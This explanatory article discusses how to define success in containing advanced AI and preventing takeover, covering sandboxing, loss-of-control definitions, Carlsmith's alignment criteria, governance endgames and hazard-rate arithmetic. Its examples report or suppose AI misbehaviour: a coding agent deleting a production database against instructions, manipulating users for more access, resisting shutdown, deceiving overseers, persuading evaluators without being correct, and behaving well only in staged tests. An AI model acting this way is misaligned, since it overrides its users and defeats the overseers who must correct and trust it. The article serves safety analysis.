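# Success criteria for containing advanced AI and preventing AI takeover

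## What containment, takeover and a success criterion mean

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect. An AI takeover would be an event or process in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against the intentions of the humans affected. Developers, governments and researchers often set a goal of containing advanced AI, preventing a takeover, or both, without saying what would count as success. A success criterion is a statement of what must be true, over what period and on what evidence, for a safety objective to count as met.

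The AI systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which are large neural networks trained on text and other data. Developers increasingly run them as agents that use tools, execute code and work through long tasks with little supervision. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. People worry about takeover mostly because of misalignment, a system's tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions. Experts disagree widely about the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes some who find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible and others who think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

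### Containment, loss of control and takeover

The nearest technical term to containment in that report's glossary is sandboxing, which it defines as "restricting an AI system's ability to directly affect the external world", for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files a program may open. Engineers can restrict access (network connections, cloud accounts, tools) and permissions (which actions the system may take through those channels). The definition covers only direct effects, but a model with no network connection can still affect the world through people who read its text and act on it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. This could happen even while the sandbox held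 on every technical measure.

Some policy writing uses "containment" to mean limiting AI as a whole, which is a job for governments. A laboratory that promises to contain a model is using the word in its technical sense.

Loss of control is a different condition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Containment can fail without loss of control, as when an agent reaches a server it was not supposed to access and an engineer kills the process ten minutes later. Loss of control is also not necessarily a takeover. A model that had copied itself onto rented machines in a dozen countries and kept paying for them would be outside anyone's control but still hold very little power. A takeover might not require an escape if people had already given AI systems authority over the money, infrastructure or weapons involved.

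Takeovers could also differ in speed. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) review the literature and distinguish "an overt and quick takeover" from a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities that ends at some trigger point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related category, passive loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily that human control erodes. The gradual versions make it hard to certify that no takeover has happened, because they have no obvious date and because "against the intentions of the humans affected" is hard to apply when people willingly gave up control bit by bit.

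### Two definitions of loss of control compared

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code supplements the EU's AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes scenarios in which systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

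The code defines loss of control by whether humans can reliably direct a system at a given moment, while the report defines it by the situation and how hard it is to undo. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the code, since the users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's definition, because people regained control easily. A company that had promised "no loss of control" would therefore arguably have broken its promise under the code's definition but kept it under the report's.

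Stix and colleagues worked from the report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that it left open whether a case where recovery is possible but very costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 chapter counts such cases, although the 2026 glossary still has the old phrase. Both definitions leave several other quantities unspecified.

"Reliably" has no numerical threshold. A model that obeys 999 of every 1,000 shutdown commands might be reliable enough for a writing assistant but not nearly reliable enough for a power grid. Neither definition sets a time limit for shutdown.

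Both definitions leave unclear what must be controlled and by whom. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can shut down every copy. Read literally, the code's definition implies that humans lose one of the three listed abilities on release day, even though each user can still switch off their own copy. The word "anyone" in the report's definition causes the opposite problem, because a stolen model run by a criminal gang is still under someone's control, as is an obedient system that a small group uses to seize a country. The code lists concentration of power as a separate example of a risk to consider.

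For how long? Neither definition includes a duration. Stix and colleagues try to supply what is missing with two scales: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then distinguish three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government risk assessment of 2011.
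- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

A programme cannot prevent every deviation, but if it aims to prevent only the strict kind, it could report success even after a disaster.

### The six parts of a success criterion

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes specification (defining a system's purpose) from verification (assessing whether the system works as specified). Safety objectives need the same distinction, because people must specify an objective before they can verify that a system meets it. A usable criterion has six parts: an outcome, a scope, a period, an accepted level of risk, the evidence required, and a person or body that decides, with a stated consequence.

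The outcome can be about losses or hazards, a distinction that Barrett and colleagues carry over to AI from safety engineering. Losses are the real-world results people want to avoid, such as deaths or economic collapse, and hazards are states of a system that can lead to losses. "Nobody comes to harm" is about losses, while "the weights stay on our machines" is about a hazard. People care about losses, but they can usually observe only hazards early enough to act. Some researchers also consider losing control a harm in itself, in which case a breach with no consequences is still a failure.

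Scope covers which models, copies and places the criterion applies to, and against which adversaries. For example, the glossary of the European Commission's code defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the target. A laboratory could be secure against that team but vulnerable to a national intelligence service, and the definition at least lets outsiders see which level of security the laboratory is claiming.

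The period needs a start and an end. Under the same code, developers must maintain their security measures for a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They must also reassess their overall safety framework at least every twelve months after placing a model on the market, but this duty has no defined end.

A success criterion must include a level of accepted risk, because no finite amount of testing can show that a probability is zero. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers may express a risk as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, and they must add a safety margin. Two companies can therefore both comply while their figures are impossible to compare. The companies themselves must set the acceptable level in advance, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

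Evidence means the observations that would show the outcome holds, along with the conditions that would invalidate those observations. The European Commission's code asks developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. Most informal safety claims omit such conditions.

Last, someone has to make a decision, and that decision has to have consequences. Under the code, the developer decides, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The developer reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

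### "Keep the model contained", written out

Suppose a developer plans a training run of about two months. In the later weeks, the model uses tools to practise software tasks inside sandboxes, so it can take actions before training ends. Management's instruction is to keep the model contained. The table compares that slogan with one possible full criterion, whose figures are all invented for illustration.

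| Part | In the slogan | In the full criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Named but undefined ("contained") | No copy of the weights leaves the registered machines, and no connection from the model to an unlisted machine lasts more than one minute |
| Scope | Partly there ("the model") | Every saved version and running instance on this cluster; both the model's own actions and an outside team of the size in the EU code |
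| Period | Missing ("keep" has no end) | From the first training step until the developer deletes the weights or moves them to a deployment system with its own criterion, and at most 90 days |
| Accepted risk | Missing | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of either failure within the period |
| Evidence | Missing | Network logs on hardware the model cannot write to; a daily check of weight copies against a register; results of staged escape attempts |
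| Decision | Missing | A security officer outside the training team reviews the evidence weekly and halts the run at any failure; only the board can restart it |

Some of this is ordinary practice. The European Commission's code already lists an internal register of every device that stores unreleased weights, with alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device.

Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the model opens a forbidden connection at some point in the run, and a 1 in 20 chance that the automatic cut-off then fails. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so this route alone uses up the whole risk allowance and leaves none for theft of the weights by outsiders. Unlike the slogan, the risk figure forces the developer to improve the cut-off, make the forbidden connection less likely, or admit to accepting more risk. The 90-day limit matters too, because a 1 in 1,000 chance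 over an unstated period has no definite meaning.

Readers can also find specific objections to the written version. Forty forbidden connections of one second each would meet the criterion. A critic may find that far too lax, but two people can settle whether one minute is the right limit. The criterion also leaves out what the model writes to the staff who read its output, a gap readers would have missed if the model were simply described as "contained".

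### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Much of the evidence in that table consists of proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what matters. For example, staged escape attempts stand in for real ones. Proxies are unavoidable, but they tend to become less accurate once they are used as targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a call centre manager wants callers to get help. She notices that her best staff finish calls quickly, so she starts paying a bonus for short calls. Staff begin hanging up on people with difficult problems. The average call gets shorter, but fewer callers get help. Because of the bonus, a short call is no longer a good sign that the caller was helped.

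AI training can apply the same pressure automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them better at being correct. The report calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the objective given to the system was an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Containment evidence seems vulnerable in both ways. If every alert delays the training team by a week, someone will probably find reasons to narrow the alert rules. If developers train the model on the staged escape attempts, it may learn to behave well only in staged attempts.

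A proxy can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as the proxy for both severity and persistence, though they grant that it may be imperfect. They use the same estimate for both, so the two dimensions in effect become one. A takeover that left the factories running but humans without a say could score low on such a scale, though their study leaves human disempowerment out of scope. For model tests, the European Commission's code addresses this problem as "external validity". Test results should be a good enough proxy for behaviour outside the test, and developers may show this by documenting, among other things, how the test setting differs from the real one.

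### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the capability to actively undermine human control is "not sufficient" for AI systems to do so. They would also need a propensity to use that capability harmfully and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity.

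If all three factors are necessary for the disaster, reliably removing any one of them is enough to prevent it. This is why a cap on capability, a well-aligned model and a secure sandbox can each look like a complete solution to the people working on it. But in practice, developers reduce each factor by an uncertain amount and eliminate none. The argument also covers only active loss of control. Passive loss of control, through over-reliance on AI, can happen even if no system has a harmful propensity.

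People most easily reverse the two ideas when they read test results. If the training run met its criterion, accurate logs will show no breach. But clean logs do not prove that the run met the criterion, because a breach may have gone unrecorded.

Containing one training run is not enough to prevent a takeover, because other models, including those of other developers, are running elsewhere. It is not strictly necessary either, because a model that got out might not be able to do much, or might not try. A developer that meets the criterion in the table has shown something about one cluster for at most 90 days. Any claim about takeover needs further premises about everything outside that cluster.

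## End states that would count as having prevented takeover

An end state is a condition of the world in which a safety programme has finished its task or can safely relax. The absence of a takeover so far is not enough, because that was also true before AI existed. Writers disagree about what else is required. Some define what it would take to solve the technical problem, others describe a world that would stay secure, and a few sketch scenarios in which things turn out well.

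### Carlsmith's definition

The alignment problem is, roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution by two goals. The first is safety, which he restricts to avoiding a future in which "rogue" AIs hold most of the power on Earth and have pushed humans aside or killed them. The second is gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task.

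Carlsmith wants to avoid what he calls "loss of control", which most writers call a takeover. He prefers his term because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. But many AIs with different aims could each grab some power, keep fighting among themselves and still leave humans with none.

Carlsmith calls an AI rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or deceiving its overseers. This definition excludes many outcomes people might fear. If a dictator wants an AI general to conquer a neighbouring country and it does so, the general is not rogue, though it would be if it then refused to give the army back. Voluntary transfers of power do not count either, even if AIs end up running civilisation as a result. Carlsmith grants that this could be bad, but he thinks writers on alignment too often treat it as the same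 problem as AIs going rogue.

"Access" is also a weak condition. It requires only that some humans could obtain the benefits if they chose to, so a totalitarian regime that used its superintelligence mainly for repression would satisfy it.

Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and the two together "victory". He then separates three ways of not failing:

- Avoiding the problem means that nobody builds superintelligent AI agents. Humanity is avoiding it now. People might still gain the main benefits by another route, for instance with very fast AIs that are only somewhat more capable than humans.
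- Handling it means that people build such agents and prevent a takeover, but cannot safely draw on the agents' main beneficial abilities. They might trust the agents only with mathematics, or only in extremely restrictive environments.
- Solving it means that people build the agents, prevent a takeover and become able to use those abilities safely. This always counts as victory.

A programme whose goal is to prevent takeover could in principle stop at any of the three end states. Carlsmith would accept costly non-failure if necessary, but he thinks it might not last. The benefits he cares about most are "transition benefits", meaning safe superintelligent help with designing the next generation of AI, coordinating rival developers and deciding what to do next. Giving those up could make a later takeover more likely.

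### Why he does not require safety forever

Carlsmith does not adopt any of several stricter standards. One is "safety at all scales", which would require people to be able to keep building more powerful AI safely, up to the most powerful that could ever exist. He thinks humans should not try to work out how to do that now, because the first superintelligences could do most of that work. If those systems tried their hardest and found no safe way to go further, humans planning in advance would not have found one either.

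"Fully competitive safety" would mean that safe methods burden developers so little that a careful developer could keep pace with an extremely reckless one. Carlsmith requires only that the burden be small enough, given the actual competition, that no takeover results. "Complete alignment" would mean that AIs fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. He considers this unnecessary because people can also limit an AI's options, give it firm prohibitions and keep the ability to correct it.

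Permanent safety strikes him as an attempt to "grip too hard". "It is not for us to solve the whole future," he writes. His definition also excludes near-term safety, which he puts at roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences. So one developer could solve the problem while a rogue AI was already loose elsewhere, or while more reckless rivals held most of the power. He leaves out near-term safety mainly to keep his essays on technical matters, and partly because some ways of stabilising the world, such as heavy top-down control, are frightening too.

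Carlsmith's case against requiring permanence seems good, partly because nobody could ever confirm that permanence had been achieved. But his reasons for leaving out the next few decades mostly concern the scope of his essay series. A government trying to prevent a takeover cannot adopt his definition unchanged, and he describes it as very far from enough on its own.

The definition describes the outcome in detail but is much less detailed about the other five parts of a criterion. Its scope is uneven, since Safety covers every AI on Earth while Benefits need reach only some humans. It covers only the period up to the moment of success, so a developer could solve the problem and humanity could still lose control the next day. It sets no accepted level of risk, and Carlsmith leaves open how much danger the benefits would justify. It also doesn't specify who would declare success or what decision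 would follow.

Carlsmith's earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024) divides a safety goal into six components: the system's capabilities, what it must not do, what people can get it to do, how competitive the methods are, how confident people want to be that all this holds, and whether the methods would work on more capable models. On confidence, he writes that "strictly speaking, no verification is necessary". The system must have the right properties, but nobody has to know that it does. This standard is reasonable for defining a research problem, but a laboratory can't use it to tell when it has finished.

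### Success under heavy control

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's notes objected that the definition was too broad. The reader would not call alignment solved if people got useful work out of superintelligent AIs only through intense or exploitative control. The reader proposed adding a requirement that people avoid takeover without using control far more intense than what is acceptable to use on humans today.

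Carlsmith replied that control affects which options an AI has, while alignment affects which of them it is motivated to choose. Good outcomes among humans almost always depend on both, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume that limiting an AI's options is hopeless. He conceded that it seems odd to call the problem "solved" when the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their guards at the first decent opportunity, and he wondered whether to name it after the existential risk from power-seeking AI instead. He also considered adding a requirement to treat AIs in a morally appropriate way, but expected the complications to be severe enough to need separate discussion. The standards we apply to humans might not fit AIs anyway, if AIs' interests carry no moral weight or call for something different.

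The 2025 essay keeps the broad definition and deliberately leaves the AI's motivations open. In an appendix, Carlsmith warns that if AIs are moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake), nearly all the techniques he discusses raise disturbing ethical questions.

The objection is about safety as well as ethics. A system that needs constant guarding can satisfy the definition today as well as one that doesn't, but it is likely to fail much sooner. Requiring a period without a takeover, say thirty years, would partly distinguish the two without deciding how AIs should be treated. It would not answer the ethical complaint, because a prison-like system could also prevent a takeover for thirty years.

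Another reader in the same discussion doubted that human control could last. This reader argued that if rivals can secretly amplify their own intelligence and productive capacity, the most vicious of them will eventually win, so the least bad end state is to hand control to a being better than humans. In his notes, Carlsmith treats a supposedly benign takeover as an extreme last resort. Each side considers the other's end state too dangerous, and the disagreement seems to depend largely on whether safeguards against a vicious human could hold for long without becoming draconian.

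Whether a lawful transfer of power to AIs counts as a takeover depends on the definition. In another exchange, a reader described a future in which AIs gain legal rights and lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power, while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith answered that if AIs not descended from humans held most of the power, he would call this a takeover, and a bad one if the future they created had very little value. He added that the exchange was pushing him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers. His 2025 essay counts only rogue behaviour, so this future would pass its Safety test.

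### The case for a theory of victory

*AI governance needs a theory of victory* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) starts from the world that governance should produce, rather than from a technical problem as Carlsmith does. The paper calls this goal existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A theory of victory combines such an endgame with a strategy for reaching it.

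The group criticises AI governance for usually working from a list of threats, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and trying to block each one. Measures against one threat can undermine measures against another, and different organisations may be pursuing incompatible futures without noticing. The group compares this to teaching chess beginners to avoid every opening trap separately, when it is often easier to teach them one sound arrangement of pieces to aim for. The essay *What does success look like?* similarly argues that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because someone had a plan and people followed it, "rather than just continually dodging mistakes and putting out fires".

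A described end state gives direction that a list of threats cannot. A government can ask whether a proposed law brings that state closer, and two organisations can discover that they want different things. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because a beginner can set up the pieces without thinking much about the opponent, while AI developers and rival states will respond to any plan that constrains them. Convergence Analysis also wants a theory of victory to work across all plausible scenarios. This turns the theory into a set of conditional plans (if this scenario holds, pursue that endgame), which loses some of the promised clarity.

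The group requires an endgame to be secure and to preserve optionality, meaning that humanity can still change its mind and does not get stuck in a miserable or mediocre future. A strategy must be plausible and prescribe action.

Existential security is a more complete criterion than Carlsmith's. It covers all existential risk from AI, so a world could prevent takeover and still fall short because of misuse. To define the period and the level of risk, the group suggests an "expected time to failure" of several hundreds or thousands of years. The lower end of that range allows more risk than the word "negligible" suggests. If the danger were the same every year, an expected 500 years would mean about an 18% chance of failure in the first century. The criterion also doesn't specify what evidence would show that it has been met, or who would decide. Nobody can observe an expected lifetime of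 several centuries, so any such figure must come from an argument about what is keeping the state in place.

### Three endgames and what must hold

Under a moratorium, countries agree not to develop AI beyond some threshold, and keep to this indefinitely. Every actor able to go further has to refrain, even though advanced AI would offer large benefits and a possible strategic advantage. At a minimum, strong international institutions would need effective control over access to computing power. Convergence Analysis thinks a moratorium would keep humanity's options open, since it could be lifted once robust safeguards existed. It calls the coordination required unprecedented and finds the historical record mixed: efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have largely worked since the Cold War, but disarmament has gone less well.

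The "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from developing dangerous AI. It could solve the enforcement problem, but its goals would have to be right and stay right. Any mistake in building it might be irreversible. If humans keep control over it, whoever holds that control becomes a weak point that malicious or foolish people could exploit.

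Convergence Analysis's rule for choosing between a leviathan and a moratorium is that a leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) is more likely to pursue problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed unaided. Taken literally, this compares the wrong quantities. Suppose the chance of problematic goals is 40% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 30%. Under this rule, the leviathan isn't worth it, yet its goals would be sound 60% of the time, twice the moratorium's chance of success. A better rule would compare the two chances of success and then consider how bad each failure would be. There might be time for another attempt after a moratorium collapsed, but probably not after a leviathan turned out to be hostile.

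Defensive acceleration aims for a world where the defensive uses of advanced AI, such as in cybersecurity and pandemic protection, stay ahead of the offensive ones. No technology would be permanently off limits, but some would have to wait until defences were ready. Governments would need to fund defensive work and discourage or ban offensive work, because profit-seeking companies would not reliably favour defence. People often cannot tell in advance whether a technology they are developing will favour offence or defence. The group suggests this approach may work better alongside another endgame, such as a moratorium, than alone.

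The three endgames differ in what inspectors could check. Under a moratorium, they could look for large training runs, although computing power is only a proxy for danger. With a leviathan, they would have to determine the goals of a very capable AI, which is much of the alignment problem. For defensive acceleration, they would have to judge a balance between technologies that may not exist yet. Convergence Analysis does not endorse any of the three, but asks organisations to state which they favour.

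### Success stories and luck

*What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) presents six short stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well. In one, alignment is much easier than expected. In another, a combination of testing, monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms improves faster than AI systems learn to evade it. In a third, a financial AI causes a huge market crash, after which governments regulate strictly and researchers gain time. The other three involve cooperation led by the United States and China, a state project with a large lead, and luck.

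Some of these stories hardly describe an end state. The cooperation story comes closest, because its restrictions last until international projects develop AI that is robustly aligned with human values. The market crash story ends with tighter rules and better research, and readers have to guess whether those are enough to prevent takeover.

One reader asked how stable the successes were. A stable failure is easy to picture, the reader said, because death is permanent, but it is harder to picture a success that would let the field stop working on the problem. A commenter replied with a prediction of a mixture of approaches that "never feels fully stable", similar to today's arrangements for nuclear weapons but more precarious. The commenter thought real stability would probably need either very tough governance or high-trust cooperation.

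The story "Alignment by chance" depends most explicitly on luck. Safety research produces no breakthrough, but the first transformative AI happens to do roughly what its operators intend. The operators then use it to develop reliable alignment methods for later systems, and governments and companies enforce the use of those methods. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this unlikely because it requires both the initial luck and a successful strategy for preventing anyone from deploying an unaligned system.

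The story also doesn't explain how the operators would know that they were lucky. Without a breakthrough in safety research, they may have no good way to tell, because a deceptive system could also offer them alignment methods, and its offer might look much the same. They would have more than luck to depend on only if people could check the methods without relying on the system that produced them.

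Holden Karnofsky gives luck a larger role in *Success without dignity* (2023). He estimates a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem barely grow and produce no surprising insights. He argues that aligning roughly human-level AI might be cheap and easy, so that aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People and aligned AIs could then use that advantage to suppress the misaligned ones. He admits that such a world would still be in some danger.

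Karnofsky does not recommend relying on luck. He thinks most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and that imperfect research, monitoring and security can each add to whatever luck there is. Convergence Analysis rules out "getting lucky" as a strategy because it tells nobody what to do. Its example is an unforeseen technical barrier that halts AI development indefinitely. Such a barrier might well produce a secure world, so the resulting endgame could still be acceptable even though the group rejects luck as a plan.

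### Outcomes and justified confidence

Whether a lucky escape counts as success depends on the type of criterion used. An outcome criterion requires that the system is in fact safe, or that no takeover happened. A confidence criterion requires that people have good enough grounds to believe this. A case can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

| | People have good evidence of safety | People lack good evidence of safety |
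|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Meets both criteria | Meets the outcome criterion only |
| The system is dangerous | Meets the confidence criterion only | Meets neither |

Suppose a developer's best evidence leaves a 30% chance that a new system would seize power if it could. The developer releases it anyway, and it turns out to be harmless. The release is a success by the outcome criterion, but by a confidence criterion with a limit of 1 in 1,000, it was 300 times too risky regardless of the result. Now suppose a second developer has sound evidence that puts the chance at 1 in 2,000, but its system does seize power. That developer met the confidence criterion but failed the outcome criterion.

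No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a criterion based only on outcomes has been met for about eighty years. Convergence Analysis nevertheless denies that the world has reached existential security from nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if nuclear powers behave sufficiently like rational agents. The record is some evidence that the arrangement works, but a fragile arrangement could have produced the same record through luck.

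Carlsmith's definition is based on outcomes, which is sensible for a statement of what people ultimately want. Evidence matters here only as a guide to whether humans will keep control. A criterion based on confidence is also open to Goodhart's law, since a developer can focus on producing convincing evidence instead of building a safe system.

But a board deciding whether to release a model cannot know the outcome in advance. Even some time after the release, a lack of incidents could mean that the system is safe or that it is waiting for a better opportunity. The board can only ask how strong its evidence is and how much risk remains. A success criterion that includes evidence and an accepted level of risk is therefore not met at the moment of release in "Alignment by chance", even though everyone in the story survives.

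## Objectives with no end date

An instruction to prevent an AI takeover, read literally, is open-ended. It covers every year from now on, with no stated point at which it has been achieved. Even small yearly risks add up to a large one over a long enough period. The organisation responsible also has no obvious moment to stop, and it may need harsher measures as the technology gets cheaper.

### How yearly risks add up

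The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, provided it has not yet happened. Call it p, and suppose it is the same every year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − p. For a world that has got through the first year, the chance of getting through the second is again 1 − p, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of getting through T years is therefore:

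(1 − p)^T

With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 0.1% a year, it is about 90%. But the lower hazard only delays the decline, since the chance of surviving 1,000 years is also about 37%. For any constant hazard above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. This is why Convergence Analysis considers any non-negligible existential risk unsustainable.

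The result changes if the hazard falls. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving for all time is then 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, or about 90%. It stays this high because the chance of ever failing cannot exceed the sum of the yearly hazards, which is 10% over all time.

The hazard has to fall fast enough, though, for the long-run chance of survival to stay above zero. If it were 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the chance of survival would tend to zero. That chance would still be about 87% after a million years, however, so a proof of eventual failure may be of little use to a planner. A floor under the hazard matters much more. If the hazard started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each year but never went below 0.1%,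 the chance of survival would be about 84% after a century and 34% after 1,000 years.

A planner can also solve the formula for the yearly hazard. To keep the total risk over T years at or below R, the yearly hazard can be at most 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T). For a total of 5% over 20 years, the limit is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% a year.

| Period over which the total risk is 5% | Highest constant yearly hazard | As odds |
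|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.51% | 1 in 195 |
| 20 years | 0.26% | 1 in 390 |
| 100 years | 0.051% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0051% | 1 in 19,500 |
| Forever | 0 | Impossible to meet |

A 5% limit with no stated period could mean any of these rows. The figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real yearly hazard, but the rows differ enough to matter even for rough estimates.

### Existential security

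The series that shrinks by a tenth comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes. Ord used centuries instead of years. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover. Existential security is then "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Convergence Analysis applies this idea to AI in its endgame called "existential security".

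Ord wants people to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it. He does not ask for zero risk, which he calls an impossible target whose pursuit might well backfire. He treats the total risk over humanity's whole future as a budget that the generations must share. A constant risk of 1% per century would be an excellent start, but humanity would then last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived.

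Ord thinks the hazard can keep falling without each generation working harder than the last, because some work, such as building lasting institutions to manage these risks, also lowers the risk in many later periods. The stock of dangerous inventions may also be limited, so that new ones eventually stop arriving. *What is existential security* adds that the hazard may not need to fall if the future has an end. A constant hazard of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over the trillion years until some final limit, such as the death of the last stars.

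This objective is better than "prevent takeover" because it allows some risk and specifies how that risk should change over time. But it is as hard to verify as Convergence Analysis's version.

### State risks and step risks

Adding up risk by the year works better for some dangers than for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

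If takeover were purely a step risk, there would be only one dangerous transition, so (1 − p)^T would be the wrong formula. A programme to prevent takeover could close once the transition was safely over. Waiting would help only if people used the time to make the transition safer.

The risk is probably part state risk and part step risk. Developers keep taking new steps by releasing more capable models. If each release carried a 0.5% chance of takeover and there were four a year, the chance of getting through 20 years would be 0.995^80, or about 67%. This is the same formula with releases in place of years. A moratorium turns a step risk into a state risk. While it holds, nobody takes the step, but each year a country might cheat or the agreement might collapse.

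How long is it worth waiting, then? Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest timing model, people die of ordinary causes at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The launch itself has a chance p₀ of killing everyone if it happens now, and safety work shrinks that chance at a continuous rate r. The waiting time that maximises the life expectancy of people alive today is:

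t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which correspond to average remaining lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years. If safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%.

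These waits are short mainly because ordinary deaths count as a harm of waiting. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. If a planner cares only about humanity's survival, and faces a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year until the launch and none after a successful one, the best wait rises from eight months to about 29 years, given the same 20% launch risk and rate of safety progress. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, says he judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which also favours waiting. But Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which weighs the same two kinds of risk, finds that a launch risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

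The choice of whose lives to count can change the best wait before launch from months to decades. With these numbers the best wait is still finite, because some hazard builds up while people wait. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no progress.

### Success, failure and stopping

A fire brigade will never finish preventing fires, but people can still judge its work because a town has enough fires to compare one year with the next. A takeover would happen at most once, which rules out that comparison. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a takeover is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a takeover is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. After ten such years, the official should put the chance that the lower figure is right at only about 52%.

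A much longer record would help. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that natural risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and people cannot wait for one.

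Failure is almost as hard to show as success. When an AI system does something dangerous and people stop it, critics can call the incident a failure of prevention, and the agency can say that prevention worked. Either reading can support a request for more powers. Bostrom also warns that if people call for a pause, nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. But even with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, most decades would pass without one.

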